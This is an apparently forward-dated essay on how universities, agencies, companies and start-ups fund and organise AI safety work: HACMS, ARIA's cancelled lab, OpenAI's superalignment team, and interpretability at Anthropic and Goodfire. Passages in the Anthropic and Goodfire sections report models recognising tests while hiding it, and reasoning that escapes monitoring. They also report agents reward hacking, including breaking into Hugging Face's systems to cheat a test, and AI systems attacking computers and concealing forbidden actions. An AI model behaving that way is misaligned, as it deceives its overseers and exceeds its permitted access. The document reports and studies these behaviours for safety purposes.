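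The Red Team began with six weeks of full access to the original vehicles, including their source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. It could take over a small quadcopter in flight and lock out its operator. The builders then had three 18-month phases to make the vehicles more secure. In the first phase they replaced much of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines in all, and proved that it would ignore any message without the right credentials. The Red Team spent another six weeks trying to break in by radio and failed.

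For a harder test in the second phase, the builders divided the quadcopter's main computer into two compartments, one for critical software and one for an ordinary, unverified camera program. They kept the two apart with seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what every other program can do). The Red Team was given full control of the camera's compartment and attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera program, but the aircraft flew on normally. They also failed to escape from the same kind of compartment on a Boeing helicopter large enough for two people.

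These results are impressive because the attackers knew everything about the system and started with access to part of it. But the tests excluded physical attacks, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Six weeks without a successful attack doesn't prove that no attack exists. The proofs provide further assurance, but only where their assumptions hold. For example, researchers who tested compilers with random programs found bugs even in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. The bugs were in parts that were assumed to be correct. In the verified middle section, the researchers found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler they tested.

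The proofs also took a lot of work. The microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the proof tools took nine more, though ARIA puts the total at about 27. Excluding the work on tools, that is 13 person-years for 10,000 lines. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take 1,300 person-years, and probably more, because proofs of large systems tend to be disproportionately hard.

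Universities did only part of this work. Data61, an Australian government research laboratory, built seL4. Galois, a software company, designed new programming languages for the flight software, while the aerospace company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota made tools for proving properties of the whole aircraft. Boeing researchers put the results into the company's helicopter. seL4 and CompCert already existed, which gave DARPA confidence that the programme could work. HACMS is therefore better evidence that an agency can turn proven ideas into a working machine than that it can produce those ideas.

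HACMS dealt with proprietary technology in a way that might help AI safety researchers. Every team could study the open-source quadcopter, but only people with ties to Boeing could work on the helicopter. Researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter, and the Boeing-linked people then applied them to the helicopter. The team building the three-year checker could likewise develop it on openly available models and ask an AI company's staff to run it on its proprietary ones. However, an AI company may have less reason to cooperate than Boeing, which was a partner in the DARPA programme and wanted to sell aircraft to the military.

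DARPA reports that the tools have since spread to parts of the US government and to defence and commercial companies. According to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*, the programme's success also led to a clause in an American defence law, which only told the Department of Defense to study such methods. More importantly, HACMS verified ordinary software written by people, so it gives little reason to think that anyone can specify what it means for an AI system to behave well in general, let alone prove that a system does so.

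### An organisation with its own board

The machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI was the most ambitious. One new organisation would adapt the best available AI models to build models of the world, reason about them, prove that plans were safe, and train controllers. ARIA didn't know which methods would work, so it sensibly told applicants to list many ideas, since they would drop most of them.

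ARIA planned the competition in two stages. In April 2025 it offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams of one or two people, who would spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. It warned them that it might choose nobody for the main award. ARIA's main call of 25 June, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), was open to everyone, with or without a planning grant. The winner would get £18 million over two years, starting in early 2026, and would agree technical milestones with the programme team.

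Applications were 30 to 50 pages long, with up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisational ones. Applicants had to choose a legal form that would stop profit from becoming the main goal, explain how they would appoint and replace board members, and say when they would publish inventions or keep them secret. They also needed evidence that other funders would provide at least £3.6 million, a fifth of ARIA's contribution, if ARIA made the award. Ideally, they would include letters from people who had agreed to join.

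The board's sole mission had to be ensuring that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity at large. Security had to be good enough to prevent leaks of important algorithms or of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. ARIA was worried about misuse, since an AI system that can plan the operation of critical infrastructure could also be used to do harm.

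Neither universities nor for-profit companies could apply to host the work themselves, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its governance and security requirements. A university could instead create or join a separate British nonprofit with its own board. ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical laboratory, and the Alan Turing Institute, a centre for AI and data science, as examples. Companies could also set up affiliated nonprofits.

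ARIA, a public funder with a large engineering project, explicitly decided that a university was the wrong place for it. A university has many purposes, which makes it hard to give its governing body a single mission, and its buildings are full of visitors and people who leave after a few years. ARIA's reasons had nothing to do with papers, tenure or students. The problems it identified matter most for dangerous or secret work. A checker that its makers intend to give away wouldn't need this kind of security, except perhaps while they tested it on an unreleased model. ARIA made its decision before seeing what any university would propose, so the decision is evidence of what experienced funders believed, not of how universities would have performed.

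### The cancellation

Dalrymple described the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. He now expected many of the abilities he wanted to arrive without ARIA's help. He told two colleagues that the agency would more likely than not choose nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

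| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | ARIA offers planning grants for the new organisation |
| 25 June 2025 | The competition for the £18 million opens |
| 1 October 2025 | Deadline for applications |
| 17 November 2025 | Planned date for telling applicants the result |
| 28 November 2025 | ARIA publishes Dalrymple's interview about the cancellation |
| Early 2026 | ARIA drops the planned second phase of applications |
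| By May 2026 | Nora Ammann replaces Dalrymple as programme director |
| 20 May 2026 | ARIA invites proposals in cybersecurity |
| By November 2026 | ARIA has backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million |

It is not entirely clear whether applications had closed when ARIA made the decision. Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that they could stop "so close to applications closing". This probably means they stopped shortly before 1 October, but he didn't give the day and may have meant shortly after. Either way, a serious applicant had probably done most of the work by then.

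ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's software tools and the theory behind them. Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took part in the conversation that ended the competition. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, so the programme kept its founder's knowledge after the change of director.

The second phase of applications ended for a different reason. ARIA had hoped to persuade the world to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers, and a few successful products would have shown that this was practical. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that companies had made high-risk AI openly available, which the original plan had assumed might not happen. A safe product, such as a controller for one electricity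 grid, does little to reduce the risk from a dangerous model that anyone can use.

Under the original schedule, ARIA would have chosen two to four areas in July 2026 and built full products in them. One of the nine first-phase teams, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and had built mathematical models of those chains. The competition the teams had been preparing for no longer existed, but ARIA let all the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few.

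### Eight-week sprints

The new cybersecurity projects are much closer to HACMS. An attacker succeeds by finding an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. If the designers can specify everything the program should do, and prove that it does nothing else, there is no such input to find. AI has made such proofs more urgent because it finds weaknesses quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 weaknesses in Firefox in two weeks.

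AI can also reduce the work of producing the proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for these projects, cites a benchmark in which AI models had to write software to meet 12,504 specifications and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, but only 27% in Lean.

ARIA asked for teams of about two to four people, who would work in eight-week cycles until November 2027. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent Red Team, which can watch the whole process, then spends a week trying to break the component and writes a report. In the last week, the builders study the report and agree a new target with ARIA.

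Eight weeks is very short for research, and Manso's theory would predict cautious targets if a failed cycle ended the grant. But a team that fails normally gets a new target, so teams have some room to be ambitious. ARIA can also use the Red Team's reports to judge engineers without relying on papers or on the engineers' own account of their progress. This is a considerable strength that other funders of safety tools could copy.

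A project that began on 1 September 2026 has time for eight cycles. ARIA expected computing to cost up to £200,000 per cycle on average, or £1.6 million for all eight. The eight projects received an average of £2.75 million, which would leave £1.15 million for everything else at that maximum. A team could therefore spend more on AI and computers than on people, whereas most of a traditional engineering grant goes to salaries.

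The eight projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Universities and companies can lead these projects directly, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page invites proposals from academia, industry and nonprofits. Applications are limited to five pages. ARIA also ran a further round that closed on 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

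### Was ARIA right to stop?

Dalrymple's forecast has held up well so far. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that by November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and several start-ups were building AI to verify software. Inc. Russia describes a university researcher's AI tool that verified the protocol behind the messaging service Signal in half a day for less than $500. Three specialists had needed five months to do a similar job by hand. If ARIA had founded the laboratory in January 2026, its staff would have spent their first year competing with companies that had far more money.

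But the same argument could count against ARIA's new projects. &Truth, one of the start-ups, has raised $70 million, and Harmonic has raised $295 million, which is several times the budget of Safeguarded AI. If the agency wants to pursue goals that nobody else will reach, it has to ask what eight small teams can add. The best answer is probably that ARIA's tools will be open source, and that some of them help people with the specifications.

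The new verification methods look weakest in their specifications. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications can create a false sense of security. Klein led the original paper on seL4, so he is not opposed to proofs. Will Wilson's company, Antithesis, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further flaws by testing the verified code. Wilson sells testing, so he has a reason to stress the limits of proofs, but the flaws were in his own company's software. Companies that sell verification may not spend much on helping customers question the results, so funding that work seems a good use of public money.

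ARIA spent the £18 million on other parts of the programme, so the cancellation didn't return it to taxpayers. But stopping then was far cheaper than discovering a year later, with staff hired and an office secured, that the work was no longer needed. The planning grants cost at most £1 million and gave ARIA several months to watch AI progress before committing to the rest.

That flexibility depended partly on unpaid work by applicants. ARIA had been seeking expressions of interest in the organisation even before the first call. If ten teams without planning grants each put six months of one person's time into an application, they would do five person-years of unpaid work, worth about £800,000 at the nonprofit salary assumed earlier. Applicants also had to ask donors for conditional promises and potential colleagues for letters, and may find it harder to ask again. ARIA could have partly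 compensated them by promising a fixed payment for every complete application. Ten payments of £50,000 would have cost less than 3% of the grant.

ARIA had planned unusually carefully for what would happen to the programme's software, but it cancelled that plan along with the research. The new organisation was going to take over the software in August or September 2027, when the teams writing it finished. Ammann's revised thesis lists the maintenance and governance of the tools after the programme ends as an open question. The programme ends in December 2027, so ARIA has about a year to find another owner.

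Britain also lost a nonprofit with a board whose only duty was to the public. AI companies may supply the technical abilities that ARIA wanted, but they won't supply an institution of that kind. Dalrymple saw progress in AI as a reason not to build a large independent laboratory, but Resolution's founders saw the same progress as a reason to build one. Both could be right, because Resolution is studying unsolved problems in alignment, while ARIA mainly wanted technical abilities that others were about to build.

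### What the public can find out

ARIA's founders wanted it to be free of red tape, and the government exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask most British public bodies for their documents. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that a legal challenge established that ARIA must still answer requests for environmental information. Democracy for Sale, which brought the challenge, published the article from a joint investigation with the Guardian.

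The investigation found that £52 million (13%) of the £400 million ARIA had allocated over two years went to American companies or their recently created British branches. One firm registered a British subsidiary the day before it received a £10.9 million award. Rain Neuromorphics, an American company developing energy-efficient AI, received nearly £9 million. It may since have stopped trading, and ARIA has closed one of their two contracts.

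Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, said it was unclear how such awards brought the UK the benefits that ARIA's founding law requires. ARIA replied that more than 80% of its funding goes to teams based in Britain. It said that it funds foreign organisations to bring scientific expertise into the country, and that its contracts ensure that Britain benefits. One recipient, Motif Neurotech, which is developing a device for people with mental health problems, said that more than half of its award paid for work by a British start-up and that it now employs engineers in London.

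A funder of risky research will back some companies that fail, so the trouble at Rain isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. The complaint about foreign companies is partly a disagreement over whether ARIA should fund the best team in the world, which will sometimes be American, or build up British industry. Amin and Wichers could investigate only because ARIA publishes the names of those it funds. The agency also publishes its calls for proposals and a quarterly list of planned purchases, which once included a £30,000 contract for monitoring what people write about it online.

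The National Audit Office audits ARIA's accounts each year, and Parliament can question the agency's leaders. An audit can show whether ARIA recorded its spending properly, but not whether cancelling a laboratory was wise. To judge that, outsiders depend on what the agency chooses to tell them. Dalrymple's interview was unusually frank, and few funders would publish a conversation in which they decided to abandon a competition. But applicants can't use freedom of information law to find out how many others applied, whether anyone read their proposals, or what the reviewers thought.

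The case for the exemption is that a small agency shouldn't spend its time answering requests, and that people take fewer risks when they expect to defend every email. But DARPA is subject to the American freedom of information law and still funded HACMS. ARIA could keep its directors' discretion and publish more after funding decisions, such as the number of applications and anonymous summaries of the reviews. Goldstein and Kearney needed ARPA-E's internal records to study its funding choices, and anyone studying ARIA the same way will need its permission.

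## Company laboratories and safety start-ups: case histories

ARIA cancelled its laboratory because it expected AI companies to do much of the work anyway. Companies have most of what the three-year checker needs. They already employ engineers who can make software run on thousands of chips, and a manager can start a project without writing a grant proposal. A team there could also try the checker on the company's unreleased models.

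Companies rarely promise to keep a project going. Managers may end one because they need its engineers for a product launch or have lost faith in the method. They may also keep the results secret if they decide that publishing them would help competitors. If managers review a project every quarter, and each review has a 5% chance of ending it, the project has only a 54% chance (0.95^12) of lasting three years.

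The same freedom lets a company expand safety work quickly. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next big model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. That is more people than Resolution hopes to employ in two years. But much of this work is security rather than research, and Anthropic can move the staff back just as quickly.

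### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on a vast amount of computing power. To check the system's safety, the team would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to test whether its methods caught them.

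OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. It disbanded the team after ten months, in May 2024, and reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They all said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely turned down the superalignment team's requests. So the team had a four-year promise and had to compete for chips every three months. One source added that nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The source described three possible readings:

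| Reading of the promise | Years 1 to 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% a year | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% a year | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1–2% a year | 14–17% |

These are percentages of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then doubled every year, even the most generous reading would give the project only 2.5% of it by the fourth year.

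A New Yorker investigation later found that the team got 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary of the article, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That figure fits the last reading, so OpenAI may not have been behind schedule in the first year. This defence is weak, though, because OpenAI disbanded the team long before the large final share was due. The announcement had also said that many teams would contribute, which might have let OpenAI count computing that other groups used. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

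Leike resigned and wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the sources thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win it more chips. The four-year research programme had depended heavily on Sutskever's standing in the company.

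Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and set out a different approach, with more emphasis on rigorous testing and quick feedback for the models OpenAI was developing and less on theories about how to make future models safe. OpenAI moved the superalignment researchers into its wider research division. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took the case for this approach seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

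Spreading a company's safety researchers across many groups has some merit. A method for making models safe is useful only if the people who train the models adopt it, and they may ignore a separate team. But once the researchers are spread out, it is nobody's job to protect a four-year project from quarterly deadlines.

In 2026, Altman explained his changing commitments by saying that things in AI change extremely quickly, The Decoder reported. They do, and ARIA changed its plans for a similar reason. But rapid change is a better reason to revise a research plan than to withhold chips, because a team that has to revise its plan still needs chips to run experiments.

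The superalignment team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. According to one of Kahn's sources, a shortage of computing power kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, so nobody can know whether they would have worked.

### Anthropic's attempt to explain neural networks

Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside AI models. It wanted to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. The team's collection of papers, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, goes back to December 2021. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the work as urgent, and he hoped it would succeed before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

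The main obstacle was that a single neuron (one of the network's basic units) often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's best-known answer was dictionary learning, which looks for combinations of neurons that stand for one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of an imagined network in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A network with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million such pairs, so it could represent far more concepts than it has neurons. People can't check them all, so researchers train a second network to find the useful ones.

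Dictionary learning worked well in 2023 on a tiny model with 512 neurons. By 2024 and 2025 it looked much less promising, according to Astral Codex Ten. Different teams got different results from the same model. A combination of neurons that researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text unrelated to religion. In practical tasks such as detecting lies, the method generally did no better than simpler ones.

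A professor who won a three-year grant in December 2021 would have had to apply for renewal during this disappointing period. Anthropic kept paying, which fits Manso's theory that funders should tolerate early failure.

In May 2026, the company published a different method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described how to turn a model's internal activity into ordinary English. The activity at one point in the model is a long list of numbers, *h*. The method uses two further copies of the model:

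1. The first copy reads *h* and writes a short description in words.
2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers, giving *ĥ*.
3. Training rewards both copies for making *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*.

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't reconstruct it, so the descriptions should become more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this happened in three Claude models. But the training never directly rewards a description for being true or easy to understand, so the two copies could in principle end up using wording that helps reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The team therefore checked its main findings with other methods.

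Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity represented a situation as a test, although its written output never mentioned this. These cases matter because a model might behave better in tests than in real use. An outside group would have needed access to the model's internals to do this work, as well as a lot of hardware. For a model with a trillion parameters, the original and two copies would fill the memory of 75 of the A100 chips described earlier before any training began.

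The paper has 20 authors, all at Anthropic. One is Daniel Ziegler, who led the paper on Redwood Research's injury filter, so an AI company now benefits from some of the staff training Redwood paid for. Anthropic also released its training code and versions of the tool for popular open models, which university groups can use.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the long attempt at full understanding. The new tool describes what a model's activity contains, but doesn't explain step by step how the model produced it. Someone could perhaps have invented the tool without five years of studying neurons. But those years gave Anthropic a team of specialists and other methods for checking the tool's descriptions.

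### Why the team changed course

On 3 December 2026, the interpretability team announced that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this change happened over the past year. The team had found it difficult to explain completely how a model works, but translating the model's activity into text was going well.

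The need had also become more urgent. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is an easy way to spot trouble, but this method is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic also had real incidents to investigate, including AI systems attacking other people's computers and trying to hide forbidden actions. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models in use are now based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

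These are safety reasons, and the interpretability team still exists, so this case differs greatly from superalignment. They are also convenient reasons for a company, since investigating an incident helps repair its reputation. The change may well be right, but a team that works on problems due within 18 months will probably choose methods it already partly understands.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues said they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where practical tests could measure progress. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests as an influence on this thinking. Researchers at the two companies read each other's work and face similar pressures, so they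 may abandon the same idea at about the same time. Resolution's founders had this kind of convergence in mind when they complained that company teams pursue too few approaches.

### What investors will pay for

A safety start-up has more freedom than a team inside an AI company, but its investors need to make money. Most start-ups fail, so the few successes have to cover the losses on the rest. Suppose an investor wants to triple the money in a fund, and one start-up in ten succeeds while the others return nothing. The successful one must return 30 times what the investor put in. If the investor paid $10 million for 20% of it, that share must grow to $300 million, which would value the whole company at $1.5 billion.

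If companies of this kind are worth ten times their annual sales, the start-up needs sales of $150 million a year. That would take a dozen AI developers paying $12.5 million each, or 1,500 ordinary businesses paying $100,000 each. The second market looks easier to build, and selling to ordinary businesses favours tools for everyday problems, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files.

Investor funding leaves out a lot of useful safety work. Businesses will pay for a tool that prevents their own losses, but most won't pay much to prevent harm to strangers. A free safety test is a public good, so an investor would earn little from it even if everyone relied on it. The same is true of a careful demonstration that a popular method doesn't work, because it mostly saves other people money.

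Venture capital still has some advantages for founders. There are many more venture investors than large AI safety donors, and a start-up that sells its tool finds out fairly soon whether anybody wants it. A founder can also combine the two, using donations for research and investment for a product.

### Goodfire

Goodfire sells tools for looking inside AI models. In April 2025 it raised $50 million from investors that included Anthropic. Its main product, Silico, comes in versions for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision. Only some of this concerns AI safety. A drug company that studies proteins with AI may pay to learn what its model has discovered, and the same engineers can serve both markets.

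Some of Goodfire's safety research also has obvious customers. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) deals with AI agents that get a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire found a pattern in models' internal activity that accompanies this behaviour, and built probes to detect it. A probe is a simple formula that combines the numbers inside a model into a single value and raises an alarm when that value is high. It needs so little computing that a company can run it continuously.

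Goodfire describes a dramatic case of reward hacking, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how to cheat on a test. Reward hacking is also an ordinary commercial problem, since a business that pays an agent to fix its software doesn't want one that merely makes the tests pass. Investors should be interested in this kind of reliability problem because the customers harmed by it would benefit directly from a solution.

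Goodfire also publishes work that is harder to sell. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, its researchers replicated one of Anthropic's methods and tested it on a case where they already knew the answer. Scientists often complain that nobody gets credit for such checks.

In October 2026, Goodfire published a much bolder piece of basic research, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which Cammarata argued that individual neurons are far easier to understand than most researchers had believed. For example, one famous neuron in an image model seemed to respond to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related functions,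 and 2–4% remain unexplained.

Some people at OpenAI called this a historic breakthrough, while several specialists thought it was merely good. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, took a position in between and warned that the 90% isn't directly comparable with an earlier estimate of 1.7%. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* was hopeful but said that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about neurons but wrong about what this means. Researchers who know what most neurons respond to would also still have much to learn about how they combine to produce a lie.

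Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme soon tested whether neurons are useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped find hidden behaviour that somebody had trained into a model.

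Goodfire, an investor-funded company, argued that the original aim of interpretability was within reach, less than two months before Anthropic's team announced its move towards quicker results. This fits poorly with the simple theory that investors pay only for products. Goodfire's investors may accept basic research because it attracts good staff and customers, or because a breakthrough could create a huge market. Because Goodfire sells tools for reading neurons, it also has an interest in persuading people that neurons can be read. However, other researchers can check the claim on Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download.

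### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, began as a nonprofit in 2023. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes what researchers in the field still don't know. Six people from Apollo wrote it with staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, other nonprofits and several universities. Such a guide may save other groups months of reading, but it seems unlikely that anyone would buy it, and an investor would probably have preferred the six to work on a product.

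The list of authors also shows how small this field is. Bilal Chughtai, one of the two lead authors, was at Apollo in January 2025 and by December had co-written the Google DeepMind team's new plan. Another author, Atticus Geiger, co-wrote Goodfire's 2026 paper about reward hacking. Jack Lindsey, who explained the change at Anthropic, is also on the list. Hiring such people away from a nonprofit has the same hidden downside as Resolution's recruitment.

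A nonprofit can sell services but not shares, so to raise venture capital it has to create a company or become one. Even a public-benefit corporation has shareholders who want a return, which makes a free guide to open problems harder to justify.

### Does it help safety or sales?

Supporters of company laboratories argue that safety methods need testing on the systems that matter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* is a good example. It compares how OpenAI's models behaved in tests with how they behaved in real use. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, which may be surprising for models that spend a lot of time guessing what a test is for. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. An outside group could not have made this comparison, even with thousands of chips, because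 it doesn't have the records of real use.

Amodei also argues that a successful company can improve its competitors. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that applicants may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He objects, too, that Anthropic is also encouraging its competitors to race towards more powerful AI.

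Opponents go further and advise engineers not to take safety jobs at these companies. They point out that training on human preferences, which began partly as safety research, made chatbots good enough to sell. Tests for dangerous abilities can show developers what to improve, and a better understanding of neural networks may help them build stronger ones. On this view, company safety teams mainly make it easier to keep building AI. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticized Anthropic on related grounds, citing its custom chips, its $500 billion in computing deals and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, describes Amodei's reply, which listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model.

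Both sides are partly right, because the same tool can make each use safer and increase the number of uses. Suppose a monitor makes an AI agent 30% less likely to cause an accident on each task, and customers therefore give agents twice as many tasks. The expected number of accidents then rises by 40% (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). If the monitor doesn't affect how much customers use the agents, it reduces expected accidents by 30%. Nobody has good estimates of how much interpretability, or most other safety research, increases the use of AI.

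A donor who wants to pay for the three-year checker can avoid part of this argument by asking whether companies would build it anyway. They probably would if it found faults that annoy customers, but they have less reason to if its main effect would be to delay the release of a profitable model. Even so, a company may accept a delay. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, even though Amodei noted that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

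## What records of grants, papers and tools show about output

Public records provide only part of what a donor deciding where to put the three-year checker would need to rank universities, nonprofits, agencies and companies by output per dollar. Funders publish lists of grants, and several groups have counted safety papers, citations and staff, but there are no good public figures for what universities and companies spend on safety. A slightly different way of counting papers can also reverse the ranking.

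### Who gives how much

The November 2026 edition of Manifund's funder bulletin estimates what 13 funders gave in 2025 and what they will give in 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60m | $200m |
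| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons, where part-time evaluators advise donors | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m |

These add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Giving has clearly grown a lot, but neither total is exact.

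Some money appears twice in grant records because it passes through more than one funder. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and is giving away most of its last few million dollars through Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to matter much.

The sums also include money for causes other than AI. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and Macroscopic's $100 million also funds work on animal welfare. If a fifth of Coefficient's money went to other risks, the AI total would fall by $200 million, as much as Longview expects to give.

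Undisclosed grants cause errors in the other direction. Coefficient's public database leaves out the Resolution grant and its grants to Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute. The three total more than $240 million, about as much as Coefficient's main AI fund had listed for 2026 by November. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but it had not published a list of recipients by 1 November.

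Manifund also runs Trace, a database that had recorded more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion by November. Manifund compiles it from funders' lists, tax filings and recipients' announcements. AI assigns most of the labels for grants' purposes, and the entries for funders that don't report are guesses. Trace is useful for finding out who has funded an organisation, but much less so for comparing institutional forms, because NSF isn't among its sources and companies don't publish their safety teams' budgets. Philanthropically funded nonprofits are the only form whose income outsiders can follow fairly well.

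### Five ways to count a safety paper

The largest count of papers comes from *AI safety*, a page of statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University. It covers articles in English from 2019 to 2024. Carnegie Mellon University has the most, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588. The leading company, presumably Google, has 363, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the top ten companies.

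American organisations contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, so the world total must be around 56,000. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found only 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. Most research appears outside those conferences, but the definitions probably differ too. The Observatory credits 93 articles to Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, so its count may include a lot of work on the safety of ordinary machines. The conference study used a language model to sort papers into classes by title and abstract. Reliability and safety were separate classes, so a paper about the checker might not have counted as safety research.

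*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broad definition, covering policy and anything that makes models safer or more reliable before or after release, and found 1,178 papers from six American universities and five companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted only technical work on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI over two and a half years. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is narrower still in one respect, because it leaves out misuse. It covers work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended effects, and it groups papers by research agenda instead of ranking institutions.

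These studies also treat joint papers differently. Suppose a paper has five authors, the first four at a university and the last at Google DeepMind.

| Count | University's credit | Google DeepMind's credit |
|---|---|---|
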